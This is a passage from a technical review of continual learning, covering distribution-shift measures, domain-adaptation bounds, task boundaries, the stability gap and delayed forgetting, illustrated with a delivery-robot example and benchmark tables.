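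Khetarpal and colleagues describe two common assumptions about how fast an environment changes. Let f(i, t) be some property of the environment, such as the reward for an action i at time t. Under Lipschitz change, |f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| is less than C|t − t′| for some constant C, so f can change only slightly over a short interval, as when light fades at dusk. Under piecewise change, f stays constant between switching times and may jump by any amount at each one, as when a council introduces a new rule. They note that without some such assumption, the environment may give no consistent signal to learn from.

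*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* lists recurring drift alongside sudden and gradual drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* points out that a recurring change can itself be sudden or gradual, so recurrence should be classified separately from how abruptly the change happens. Most continual learning benchmarks never return to an earlier task. Lesort and colleagues accept that the lack of repetition makes forgetting easier to test, but warn that tasks rarely stay in the past in real use and that a method should not exploit their absence. They also describe streams in which the context stays the same from one step to the next with probability α. If α is 0.999, the average stay in a context is 1,000 steps.

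Khetarpal and colleagues call the driver of a change passive if the change is independent of the agent's actions, active if the actions cause it, and hybrid if both happen. Of the four sources of change in Behdin and colleagues' argument, some are passive and others are active. Khetarpal and colleagues call the driver stationary if tasks come from a fixed distribution that the agent cannot influence. The scope of a change is the set of elements it affects, which can include rewards, transitions, observations and available actions. Most of the work they reviewed varies only rewards or transitions, and they knew of no method that allowed every element to change.

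| Event | What changes | Speed | Recurs | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers move the robot to the university | Inputs, frequency of answers, some correct answers | Abrupt | Perhaps | Passive |
| Daylight fades | Inputs | Gradual | Daily | Passive |
| Council closes the green lanes | Correct answers | Abrupt | No | Passive |
| Pedestrians learn that the robot always stops | Frequency of "blocked" | Gradual | No | Active |

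Distribution shift is harder to measure when the learner's own behavior helps cause it. If pedestrians respond to how a robot behaves, images collected under its old policy may not show what it will encounter under a new one.

### Distances between distributions

If two distributions P and Q are pictured as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. Formally, it is the minimum of E|X − Y| over all ways of pairing a draw X from P with a draw Y from Q. If a measurement first follows the normal distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and later follows N(1,1), the whole pile shifts one unit to the right and W is 1.

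The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities instead of positions. It is defined as KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It measures how much more surprising data from P are, on average, under Q than under P. Between N(0,1) and N(1,1) it is 0.5 with natural logarithms, or about 0.72 bits.

KL divergence usually changes when the two distributions are swapped. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) compares a wide two-dimensional normal distribution (standard deviation 2) with a narrow one (standard deviation 0.5) whose centre is one unit away. The divergence is 2.8 bits for a learner that expects the wide distribution and meets the narrow one, but 20.5 bits the other way round. The paper argues that a continual learner often needs this asymmetry. A robot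 with harbour and university images in memory has nothing new to learn from a day of university images, but a robot that remembers only the university has something to learn when harbour images arrive. If the two kinds of image never overlap and each makes up half of any mixture, the divergence is 1 bit in the first case and infinite in the second.

Webb and colleagues prefer to track drift over time with a metric, a distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. They define the magnitude of a drift as the distance between its start and its end, and its path length as the sum of the small distances along the way. Suppose the average brightness of the robot's images rises by one unit over ten days and returns over the next ten, with nothing else changing. The magnitude over the twenty days, measured by Wasserstein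 distance, is 0 because the first and last days match, but the path length is 2 and the average rate is 0.1 per day.

KL divergence is not a metric, and adding it up along a gradual shift does not give a useful path length. If the distribution moves from N(0,1) to N(1,1) in n equal steps, each step has a divergence of 1/(2n²), so the total is 1/(2n). This total tends to zero as the steps get smaller, so a continuous drift would have length zero.

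Measuring the distance also requires choosing what to compare, such as raw pixels or a network's internal representations. Photographs of the same pavement at noon and at dusk differ in almost every pixel, while a thin chain across the path changes very few. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that differences in meaning may be easier to detect in internal representations than in raw pixels. But that distance depends on what the network has learned to represent. If it does not represent thin chains, the measured distance will not reflect their appearance.

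### From distance to error

Learning theory offers a way to connect input distance with error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source domain S, where the learner trains, and a target domain T, where it is used. Each consists of a distribution of inputs and a function that gives the correct labels. The learner chooses a rule h from a class H, and each rule assigns every input one of two labels. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's error rates in the two domains, then

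ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term is the error on the training domain, which can be estimated from labelled data. The second, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the inputs have shifted in ways that affect how often rules in H disagree. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The quantity d is called the HΔH-divergence. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single rule in H can achieve. It is large when no rule in H suits both domains.

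To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The source and target errors of h* sum to λ, so combining these steps gives the bound.

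An earlier bound in the same work uses the L1 divergence, which is based on the largest difference in probability over all measurable sets of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues reject it because finite samples cannot estimate it accurately without further assumptions, and because it includes differences that have no effect on any rule in H. They rule out estimating KL divergence for the first reason. Their own divergence can be approximated by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. The divergence, d, is 0 if the best classifier in the relevant class does no better than chance, and 2 if it separates the inputs perfectly. When d is 2, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative.

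Estimating d from m inputs per domain adds a term to the bound, 4√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where δ is the accepted chance of failure and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With 10,000 images from each district and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.19 for rules that consist of a single threshold, for which v is 1. It rises to 0.57 when v is 10. For a large neural network, the bound is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting an error rate.

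*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that the bound also covers only binary classification and that its divergence requires a difficult search over pairs of rules. Later bounds, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects, use other divergences, such as the discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues. They generally still relate target error to source error through a divergence between the domains.

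### The same distance, with and without harm

A simplified robot illustrates the terms. Let x be the width of the largest obstacle ahead, scaled to follow N(0,1) at the harbour. The pavement is blocked whenever x is above 0, and the robot has learned exactly this rule. H contains all rules of the form "blocked if x is above t".

In a district with larger obstacles, x follows N(1,1). The robot now finds 84 per cent of stretches blocked instead of 50 per cent, but its rule is still correct. The two rules in H whose probability of disagreement changes most between the harbour and the new district disagree on inputs below 0.5. These inputs have a probability of 0.691 at the harbour and 0.309 in the new district, so ½ d is 0.383. One rule is correct in both districts, so λ is 0. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 38 per cent, although the robot's actual error is 0.

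Now suppose the robot stays at the harbour, but the council lets it drive on the verge, so only obstacles above 1 block the way. The inputs still follow N(0,1), so every distance between the old and new input distributions is 0. The old rule stops the robot unnecessarily whenever x is between 0 and 1, which happens 34.1 per cent of the time. No threshold does well under both sets of rules, and λ is 0.341. The bound is exact here, but it consists entirely of λ, which the makers can't estimate without new labels.

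The input shift that did no harm can become harmful if the learned rule has a small flaw. Suppose the rules are as before, except that readings above 2 come from footbridges, which the robot could pass under but wrongly stops at. At the harbour, this makes 2.3 per cent of its decisions wrong, few enough to overlook. When the inputs move to N(1,1), 15.9 per cent are wrong.

| Change | Wasserstein distance | ½ d | λ | Bound on error | Actual error |
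|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles get larger | 1 | 0.383 | 0 | 0.383 | 0 |
| Threshold moves from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Obstacles get larger, with footbridges | 1 | 0.383 | 0.181 | 0.587 | 0.159 |

The makers therefore cannot tell from input distance alone whether the robot is failing. The error can be 34 per cent at a distance of zero, and errors of 0 and 16 per cent both occur at a distance of 1. Input distance can show that the robot's accuracy was measured on a different mix of inputs, which is a reason to collect new labels. If the makers also have reason to believe that one rule suits both districts, a small divergence limits how much worse the robot can do. They need labels or knowledge of the city to support that belief, because unlabelled images cannot.

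Forcing the distance down does not help either. Some adaptation methods transform the inputs until source and target look alike. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that such methods also change λ, which researchers usually assume to be small. In an extreme case, a network could turn every image into the same number. The divergence between the harbour and the district with larger obstacles would then be 0, but the best remaining rule would be to answer "blocked" for every image. That rule would be wrong 50 per cent of the time in one place and 16 per cent in the other, so λ would rise from 0 to 0.66.

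### Boundaries found and boundaries drawn

These measures compare two distributions, so someone must first decide which data belong to each. When the makers drive the robot from the harbour to the university, the stream has an obvious boundary, but the gradual change at dusk has none. Suppose average brightness falls steadily by 10 units over ten hours. Splitting that period into two five-hour tasks gives one boundary, with a Wasserstein distance of 5 units between the tasks. Splitting it into ten one-hour tasks gives nine boundaries, with a distance of 1 unit between neighbouring tasks.

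Whether a boundary counts as abrupt also depends on the chosen time limits. Webb and colleagues define a concept as stable if it stays the same for at least a minimum time, and a drift as abrupt if it takes no longer than a maximum time. They leave both limits to the user because suitable values differ between applications. They also argue that the usual notion of an abrupt drift assumes stable periods on either side. When one jump follows another without a pause, a series of abrupt drifts is hard to distinguish from a single long drift.

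The choice can affect which method looks best. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, the network traffic study mentioned earlier, used 40 weeks of data from a Czech university internet provider. The model was a transformer, a common type of neural network, trained on traffic from 100 busy addresses. It used the previous two days of data to forecast the traffic's average duration over the next ten minutes. Cutting the stream every 9, 30 or 44 days allows about 31, 9 or 6 complete tasks, respectively.

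They compared plain finetuning, which continues training on each new task, with experience replay, elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs. They adapted the forgetting score from accuracy to error, so a negative value means the model's final error on earlier tasks was lower than it had ever been. The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

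| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

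A researcher who used 30-day tasks would conclude that plain finetuning hardly forgets and that the remedies are unnecessary. With 44-day tasks, finetuning forgets more than any other method. Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Backward transfer also changes sign. For experience replay, it falls from 1.67 with 9-day tasks to −1.95 with 44-day tasks, so later training appears to help earlier tasks when tasks are 9 days long but harm them when tasks are 44 days long.

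The small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. Learning without Forgetting beats finetuning by 0.01 with 9-day tasks, and the standard deviations that Filat and colleagues report measure variation across the three cuts, not across repeated training runs. These figures therefore don't show whether the ranking within one cut would hold in a second run. The jump in error between 30 and 44 days is 16 to 20 points for every method, much larger than the 0.36 points separating the four methods at 30 days.

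### Checking a cut before training

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to test a cut without training a model. They compute Wasserstein distances between neighbouring tasks, which form the plasticity profile, and between tasks further apart, which form the stability profile. To compare two cuts, they measure the distance between their plasticity profiles and the distance between their stability profiles, then take the square root of a weighted sum of the squared distances. Boundary-profile sensitivity is the average difference, measured this way, between a cut and versions of it in which each boundary has moved at random by up to one day. A high value means that moving the boundaries slightly would produce a noticeably different sequence of tasks.

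They give three cases in which this can happen. A boundary may lie close to a sudden change, so that moving it slightly puts data from both sides of the change into one task. It may lie close to a brief event, such as a two-day street festival on the robot's route, so that its exact position determines whether the event belongs to one task or is split between two. Or the stream may follow a cycle, such as a weekly market, so that moving the boundary slightly can change which tasks resemble each other.

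| Average over 100 addresses | 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity (neighbouring tasks) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Stability (tasks further apart) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Boundary-profile sensitivity | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Sensitivity with all boundaries two days later | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Longer tasks lie closer to their neighbours, which suggests that much of the traffic's variation consists of fluctuations that cancel out over a longer window. A steady trend like dusk would push longer tasks further apart. Sensitivity also falls as tasks get longer, and the order stays the same after the two-day move. Results vary widely across addresses, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. Part of the trend with task length follows from the design, because one day is 11 per cent of a 9-day task but only 2 per cent of a 44-day task.

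Filat and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that structural differences of this kind predict differences in the results. The 30-day and 44-day cuts are the most similar pair, with an average profile distance of 0.75, yet their errors differ the most. The 9-day and 30-day cuts are slightly further apart, at 0.85, but their errors differ by less than 3 points. The 44-day cut is also the least sensitive to small changes in its boundaries, and it gives by far the highest errors. Sensitivity may still help identify fragile boundaries, but showing this would require moving the boundaries by a day and retraining the models.

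The errors are hard to compare across cuts because Filat and colleagues divided each target value by the largest value in that task's training data. If a forecast misses by 10 units, its squared error is 0.01 in a task whose maximum is 100, but 0.0025 in a task whose maximum is 200. Moving a boundary can move a traffic spike into another task and so change the scale of every error in both. The figures 10.58 and 30.38 are therefore on different scales. This scaling does not obviously explain the high errors at 44 days, because longer windows tend to include higher maxima, which should make errors look smaller.

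The scaling may itself add a concept shift at the boundary. The model's inputs are standardised separately for each sample, so the same two days of traffic can produce the same input in two tasks but have different correct forecasts, because the tasks have different maxima. Repeating the experiment with one fixed scale and a shared set of test dates would separate this effect from the effect of the cut.

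Filat and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of data, four methods and only windows of fixed length. They do not offer a procedure for choosing the best cut. Their results don't show how often the cut changes conclusions about forgetting in other streams, or how large the effect would be with comparable errors.

### Blurring the boundaries

Some benchmarks avoid sharp boundaries by mixing neighbouring tasks. In *Learning Representations on the Unit Sphere*, Michel, Negrel and colleagues (2023) begin with an ordinary stream of images in which each task has its own classes. They draw a number i from a half-normal distribution (the right-hand half of a bell curve) with scale σ, then move the image at position i in the original stream to a new stream. They repeat both steps until the original stream is empty.

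With σ set to 1,500, about 95 per cent of draws come from the next 3,000 images, so images from a new task start to appear before the old task has ended. Old images also linger in the queue, because each draw has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of picking the image at the front. The share of one task therefore falls gradually while the share of the next rises.

The same σ blurs shorter tasks more. With CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, split into five tasks of 10,000 training images each, the scale of the blur is 15 per cent of a task. With Tiny ImageNet split into 100 tasks of 1,000 training images each, the scale is one and a half times the length of a task, so several tasks mix at once.

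Blurring had the largest effect on OCM, an earlier method that uses the moment of a task change to preserve old knowledge. With 500 stored images, its final accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 68.5 per cent with clear boundaries to 47.4 per cent with blurred ones. OCM dropped from first place to below ordinary experience replay, which rose from 52.5 to 54.6 per cent. On CIFAR100, which has more classes, OCM lost only about two percentage points.

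OCM needs task boundaries, so for this comparison Michel and colleagues devised a rule that signals a new task whenever new classes appear and at least 100 batches have passed. They acknowledge that this rule can detect more tasks than there are. Some of OCM's drop in performance may therefore be due to false boundaries, and a better detector might prevent that part of the drop.

A blurred stream is also not always harder than one with sharp boundaries. Most of the methods in the comparison improved on CIFAR10, probably because blurring puts classes from neighbouring tasks side by side, which gives the learner some of the benefit of interleaved training. The labels also still reveal when new classes arrive, which is a strong clue to the boundary that a robot would not get if it only ever answered "clear" or "blocked".

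### Tasks without edges

When task boundaries are blurred, there is still a fixed list of tasks, and only their proportions vary. Mitchell and colleagues argue that some problems have no such list. Their example is a robot arm pushing a closed box across the floor with a single point of contact. To stop the box from turning, the arm must push along a line through its centre of mass, which depends on what is inside. A person can infer the centre's position from how the box responds and adjust the push. Each position requires a slightly different action, so any division into tasks would be arbitrary, even for someone who knew exactly where the centre was.

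This affects what a method should preserve. Suppose the boxes gradually become heavier on one side. A learner that protects its old behaviour only weakly will forget how to push the boxes that have become rare, but one that protects it strongly can't improve on the boxes that have become common. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that protection must vary across the range of boxes, and that some forgetting is desirable where the old behaviour was based on very few examples. A single forgetting score would register that improvement as damage if performance on any old example fell.

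Forcing such a problem into classes can also produce far too many classes. A common description of facial expressions records which of 12 muscle regions are active. This gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and 32 regions would give about 4.3 billion, more than the number of examples in most datasets. A method that stores a few examples per class cannot work at that scale, even though expressions vary smoothly.

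Mitchell and colleagues recommend attaching a time to each example and treating the distribution as a function of time. A task is then the average distribution over a period the researcher chooses, so the division into tasks is explicitly the researcher's choice, not a property of the stream. They support this recommendation with examples and conceptual arguments, not experiments, and they knew of no systematic study of truly continuous sets of tasks. They also acknowledge that the usual sequences of separate tasks are simple and easy to reproduce. Lesort and colleagues defend artificial benchmarks more strongly, arguing that a benchmark should isolate a particular difficulty and need not resemble real use.

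Lesort and colleagues describe cumulative performance, a measure that doesn't require task boundaries. It adds up the loss on each new piece of data, using the model as it was just before learning from it. For the robot, this would be a running record of its mistakes on the day's deliveries. The measure suits a system that learns while in use, but it covers only the situations that arise. A robot that spent the whole summer in the suburb could keep an excellent record while forgetting everything it had learned about the harbour.

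## What happens to performance when the task changes

When the robot moves from the harbour to the university, its performance can suffer in four ways. It may do badly at the university at first because it has not trained there. Its accuracy at the harbour may fall during the first updates on university images and then recover. It may lose some of its harbour accuracy permanently. After many moves, it may become worse at learning new districts, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

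The robot's final average accuracy of 0.80 doesn't show any of these four effects. The accuracy matrix does show the robot's poor first score at the university and its lasting loss of accuracy at the harbour. But if harbour accuracy had fallen to 0.50 during the first hundred updates at the university before climbing to the 0.94 in the matrix, the matrix would not show that drop. Detecting a loss of plasticity requires a second network for comparison. If the robot reaches 0.80 in its thirtieth district and a freshly initialised network reaches 0.90 there, the robot has lost some of its ability to learn.

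### First performance on a new task

*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a sudden change of task on agents built from the language model GPT-5.4-mini. The model's weights stay fixed, and each agent keeps what it learns in storage outside the model. The agents made 200 attempts at electricity tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, then switched to classification tasks and kept everything they had stored.

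Three of the agents learn from experience. OPO rewrites its own instructions, ASI adds short programs to a library, and SpeedRunner, which Huang and colleagues developed, both adds and revises programs. A fourth, ReAct, keeps nothing between attempts. When the task changed, the three learning agents moved back towards ReAct's level in both success and cost. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the two tasks requiring largely different procedures. The stored skills helped little with the new task, but they did not make the agents clearly worse than ReAct.

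After training on classification, the agents went back to the electricity task. Cost here means the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model generates.

| Agent | Change in success on electricity | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| SpeedRunner | −3.3 points | −27.1% |
| ASI | +4.4 points | +40.6% |
| OPO | −5.6 points | +6.8% |

Each agent was run three times on 30 test episodes, and the changes in success were three, four and five episodes out of 90, too few to rank the agents on retention. The agents differed more in how many programs they stored. ASI, which never deletes a program, ended with about 160, whereas SpeedRunner had about 40.

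A model's initial performance on new data can also decline without any sudden switch, because the data are newer. In 2022 Huaxiu Yao and colleagues released Wild-Time, a benchmark of five datasets that includes news classification and patient prognosis. They trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data, where performance was on average 20 per cent lower. None of the 13 existing methods they tried closed the gap. Those methods are now several years old, but the test is still useful because a random split of the same data would have hidden the decline.

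A newer benchmark, TiC-LM, applies the idea to language models. Jeffrey Li and colleagues built it in 2025 from 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model trains on the snapshots in order and is tested on text from different periods. With a suitable learning-rate schedule and a fixed share of older text in each round, continued training matched the loss of models retrained from scratch while using 2.6 times less computation. Replaying older text was essential for general web pages but mattered less in some specialised areas, so the best mixture of old and new text depended on what the model was for.

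### How the stability gap came to light

Until recently, researchers mostly tested continual learners at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested them after every update instead. They found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply just after each task switch and then partly recovered. They named this temporary drop the stability gap.

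One experiment used replay on Split-MiniImagenet, a set of photographs with 100 classes divided into 20 tasks. Its measure of worst-case performance was the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the model had learned it, averaged over those tasks. The result depended on how often the model was tested.

| Interval between tests | Average minimum accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 update | 0.5% |
| 10 updates | 1.4% |
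| 100 updates | 3.1% |
| 1,000 updates | 3.6% |

The standard average accuracy, measured at the end of training, was 32.9 per cent. Comparing the minimum accuracy with this figure overstates the temporary part of the loss, because the model also forgot a lot permanently, and the minimum reflects both temporary and permanent loss.

De Lange and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that separates the two better. It had three tasks, each with the same handwritten digits rotated further than in the task before. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent. This suggests that moving from the harbour to a very different district would cause a much deeper temporary drop than moving to a similar one, even if the final scores were close.

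The drop matters when people use the model while it is still learning. If the robot's makers train a copy in their workshop and install it after training, customers never encounter the bad intermediate versions. But a robot that learns during its rounds has to make decisions with those versions. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an adversary who controls the data stream could deliberately cause sudden shifts to lower performance for a while.

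### Why keeping the old data does not prevent it

Even when replay includes examples from old tasks in every update, performance on those tasks drops at the start of a new task and then recovers. De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting each update into two parts, a gradient that improves the new task and a gradient that preserves the old ones. When the new task begins, the network has nearly minimised its loss on the old examples, so the preserving gradient is close to zero and the new task's gradient almost entirely determines the first few updates. These updates damage performance on the old tasks, which makes the preserving gradient grow, and the network then relearns what it lost.

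A network with only two weights, u and v, can reproduce the effect. Its loss is ½(u + v)² on the old task and ½(u − 1)² on the new task. The network starts at u = 0 and v = 0, where the old task's loss is zero. Both losses are zero at u = 1 and v = −1. The table shows gradient descent on the sum of the two losses, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Update | u | v | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
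| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.59 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

On the first update, only the new-task loss changes the weights, so u rises while v stays the same. The old-task loss then pushes v down until u + v returns to 0. Smaller steps reduce the rise in old-task loss, but even with extremely small steps it reaches about 0.038 before it falls. The straight line from the starting point to the solution keeps u + v at 0, so a learner that followed it would never get worse at the old task. The objective is right in this example, and the drop in old-task performance comes entirely from the path that gradient descent takes.

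Penalties on weight changes have the same weakness. When the task switches, the weights are still at their old values, so the penalty in elastic weight consolidation is zero and does not affect the first update. De Lange and colleagues found stability gaps with this method too.

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, tested whether imperfect replay causes the drop in accuracy when the task changes. They kept all the earlier training data and trained on every task so far, so the objective was exact, but accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began. They therefore argue that researchers should work on how a network minimises its loss as well as on which loss it minimises. Earlier studies found low-loss paths between a network's solution for one task and its solution for several, which suggests that the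 drop is avoidable in real networks too.

Their own attempt to avoid it mostly failed. They used gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that directly opposes the gradient for old tasks. On rotated digits, one version combined with ordinary replay raised the lowest accuracy from 83.1 to 84.1 per cent and final accuracy from 91.9 to 93.7. On a set of natural photographs, the same version cut final accuracy from 48.6 to 23.9 per cent. In the two-weight network, projection could not help on the first update, because the old-task gradient was zero and so had no direction to protect.

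Hess and colleagues also found no clear stability gap on natural photographs when the network saw each new image only once. The gap is therefore common but not universal, and the training conditions affect its size.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can greatly affect how far accuracy falls when the task changes. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, on Split MNIST with 1,000 stored examples. Both finished with an average accuracy of about 98 per cent, but average minimum accuracy was 94.3 per cent with SGD and 48.5 per cent with Adam. Clearing Adam's record of past gradients at each task switch raised its average minimum accuracy to 81.8 per cent.

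A likely reason is that Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Those gradients are tiny once a network has converged, so the first large gradient from a new task produces an unusually large step. With Adam's usual settings, that step can be about three times as large as it would be after a reset. The two optimisers would still have scored the same on a test at the end of training.

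Another remedy is to introduce the new task gradually. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that gradually raises the weight of new examples from zero during training, and also gradually changes the weight of examples as they move into the replay memory. The method reduced the stability gap. In the two-weight network, a slower start would give v time to adjust as u changes.

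### Where in the network the drop occurs

A classifier usually consists of a large body that turns an image into features and a final layer that turns those features into an answer. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) asked which part causes the drop in performance. They trained networks with replay in the normal way, then replaced the final layer at test time with a rule that assigns each image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own.

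The averages for the nearest-average rule were computed from all the training data seen so far, to isolate the final layer's share of the drop. On CIFAR100 photographs split into five tasks, accuracy fell by up to 54 per cent of its value before the switch with the ordinary final layer, and by 14 per cent with the nearest-average rule. Across the four main comparisons, the drop was two to four times as large with the ordinary layer. Much of the information needed to recognise old classes evidently survives the switch, but the final layer temporarily stops using it correctly.

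However, the rule had an advantage because it recomputed its averages from data that a learner with limited memory would no longer have. When Łapacz and colleagues limited the rule to stored examples of old classes, the drop on the same benchmark was 24 per cent. Their measure also includes permanent losses of accuracy, and they tested only once per pass through the data, so they may have missed the lowest points. Earlier work they cite found stability gaps during the continued pretraining of large language models, and even when every task came from the same distribution. The gap can therefore occur without a change in the data, although larger changes made it deeper in the experiments with rotated digits.

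### The stability gap in reinforcement learning

The stability-gap experiments described so far used supervised learning, where the training examples are fixed. A reinforcement learner collects its own examples, so a policy that gets worse can also collect worse examples. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) tested whether the gap also occurs in reinforcement learning.

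Pusch and colleagues used two small control problems. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole, and InvertedPendulum is a similar problem with continuous forces. The agent observes four numbers in both problems. They made three tasks from each problem by multiplying these numbers by a different random orthogonal matrix for each task, which rotates or mirrors the observations without losing information. The physics, rewards and available actions stayed the same, and the input included a label for the current task.

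They tested four standard algorithms: DQN and a discrete version of SAC on CartPole, and DDPG and SAC on InvertedPendulum. Each agent could keep practising every task it had met, and it trained on equal amounts of experience from each. At each task switch, they emptied the stored experience and collected 1,000 new steps from every task so far before resuming training. They then tested the agent on all tasks every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task, and every 250 steps after that. They chose the learning rates using 10 random seeds, then ran the experiment on 50 new ones.

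In all four algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely. Pusch and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the stored experience and the optimiser's records across the switch, when they reset the exploration settings, and when they averaged only the middle half of the runs to exclude extreme results.

They also checked whether a better path existed. For each run, they took the weights at the end of successive tasks and tested policies along the straight line between them. With both versions of SAC, performance on the first task stayed close to its level at the ends of the line, although it had dropped markedly during training, as in the two-weight example. With DQN and DDPG, performance also fell along the straight line, so the test found no path that avoided the drop for these two algorithms, though a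 curved one may exist.

The study gives good evidence that the gap can occur in reinforcement learning even with full access to past tasks. It is weaker evidence of how large the gap would be in practice, because the problems are small, each sequence has three tasks, and only the observations change. Every experiment also used Adam, and given the digit results above, some of the drop might disappear with another optimiser.

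### Forgetting that appears only after later tasks

A stability gap is visible immediately and then shrinks. Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, describe damage that appears later and grows. A network that learns a class from slightly altered examples does well on normal examples of that class at first, but its accuracy on them drops as it learns other classes.

The networks learned the ten handwritten digits one at a time. In 90 per cent of the training images of the digit 3, four pixels in a corner were a constant, faint grey. All the test images were normal. The methods tested included OWM, which limits weight changes to directions that should not disturb earlier tasks, and ordinary replay. The table gives accuracy on the digit 3, in per cent.

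| Method | Training images of 3 | Just after learning 3 | After all ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWM | Normal | 99.5 | 89.3 |
| OWM | Marked | 92.9 | 51.9 |
| Replay | Normal | 99.3 | 90.2 |
| Replay | Marked | 97.8 | 72.2 |

The marks immediately reduced accuracy somewhat, but a tester who saw 97.8 per cent would have little reason to worry. Accuracy on the other digits hardly changed. When Guo and colleagues trained networks on all ten digits together, using the same marked images, the marks had almost no effect, so the loss of accuracy depended on learning the digits in sequence.

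Guo and colleagues suspect that the network uses the mark to recognise 3s, so the method protects the features of marked 3s and leaves those needed to recognise a normal 3 unprotected. When the alteration was subtler and spread over the image, accuracy fell from 89 to 51 per cent as the network learned the digit 5, and dropped again after it learned 8. In their analysis, these two digits overlapped with normal 3s more than other digits did. A method that gives different tasks separate parts of the network showed no such damage on CIFAR-10 photographs, which fits the explanation.

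The effect became large only when a high share of the images carried the mark, and it was weaker for classes that the network learned later. On CIFAR-100, altering a class lowered its final accuracy from 47.4 to 28.0 per cent when the network learned it second, but only from 31.8 to 28.4 per cent when the network learned it fiftieth.

An attacker who can slightly alter the training data for one class may cause a failure that appears only after later tasks, so a check straight after training would miss it. Dirt on the robot's lens while the robot learns to name garden hoses could cause the same failure by accident. To catch it, the makers would need to retest old classes on clean images after each later task. Guo and colleagues also reduced the damage by first training the network to put random noise into an extra "reject" class, which raised final accuracy on the digit with OWM from 51.9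 to 85.2 per cent.

### When learned classes change

In the cases so far, the test images of old classes have stayed the same. In use, old classes can change while the learner is learning new ones, as when the council replaces the city's dustbins with a new model while the robot is learning to name garden hoses. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks that combine new classes with changes to old ones in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*. They call the change concept drift, but it is closer to a covariate shift because only the images change and the labels stay the same.

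In the paper's version of CIFAR-10, the network learns ten classes of photographs in five tasks. At one or two points, all the classes it has already learned return in an altered form. These are the final accuracies, in per cent, for ordinary replay without adaptation to the change.

| Stored images | No change | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 29.3 |
| 5,000 | 66.2 | 47.6 | 36.1 |

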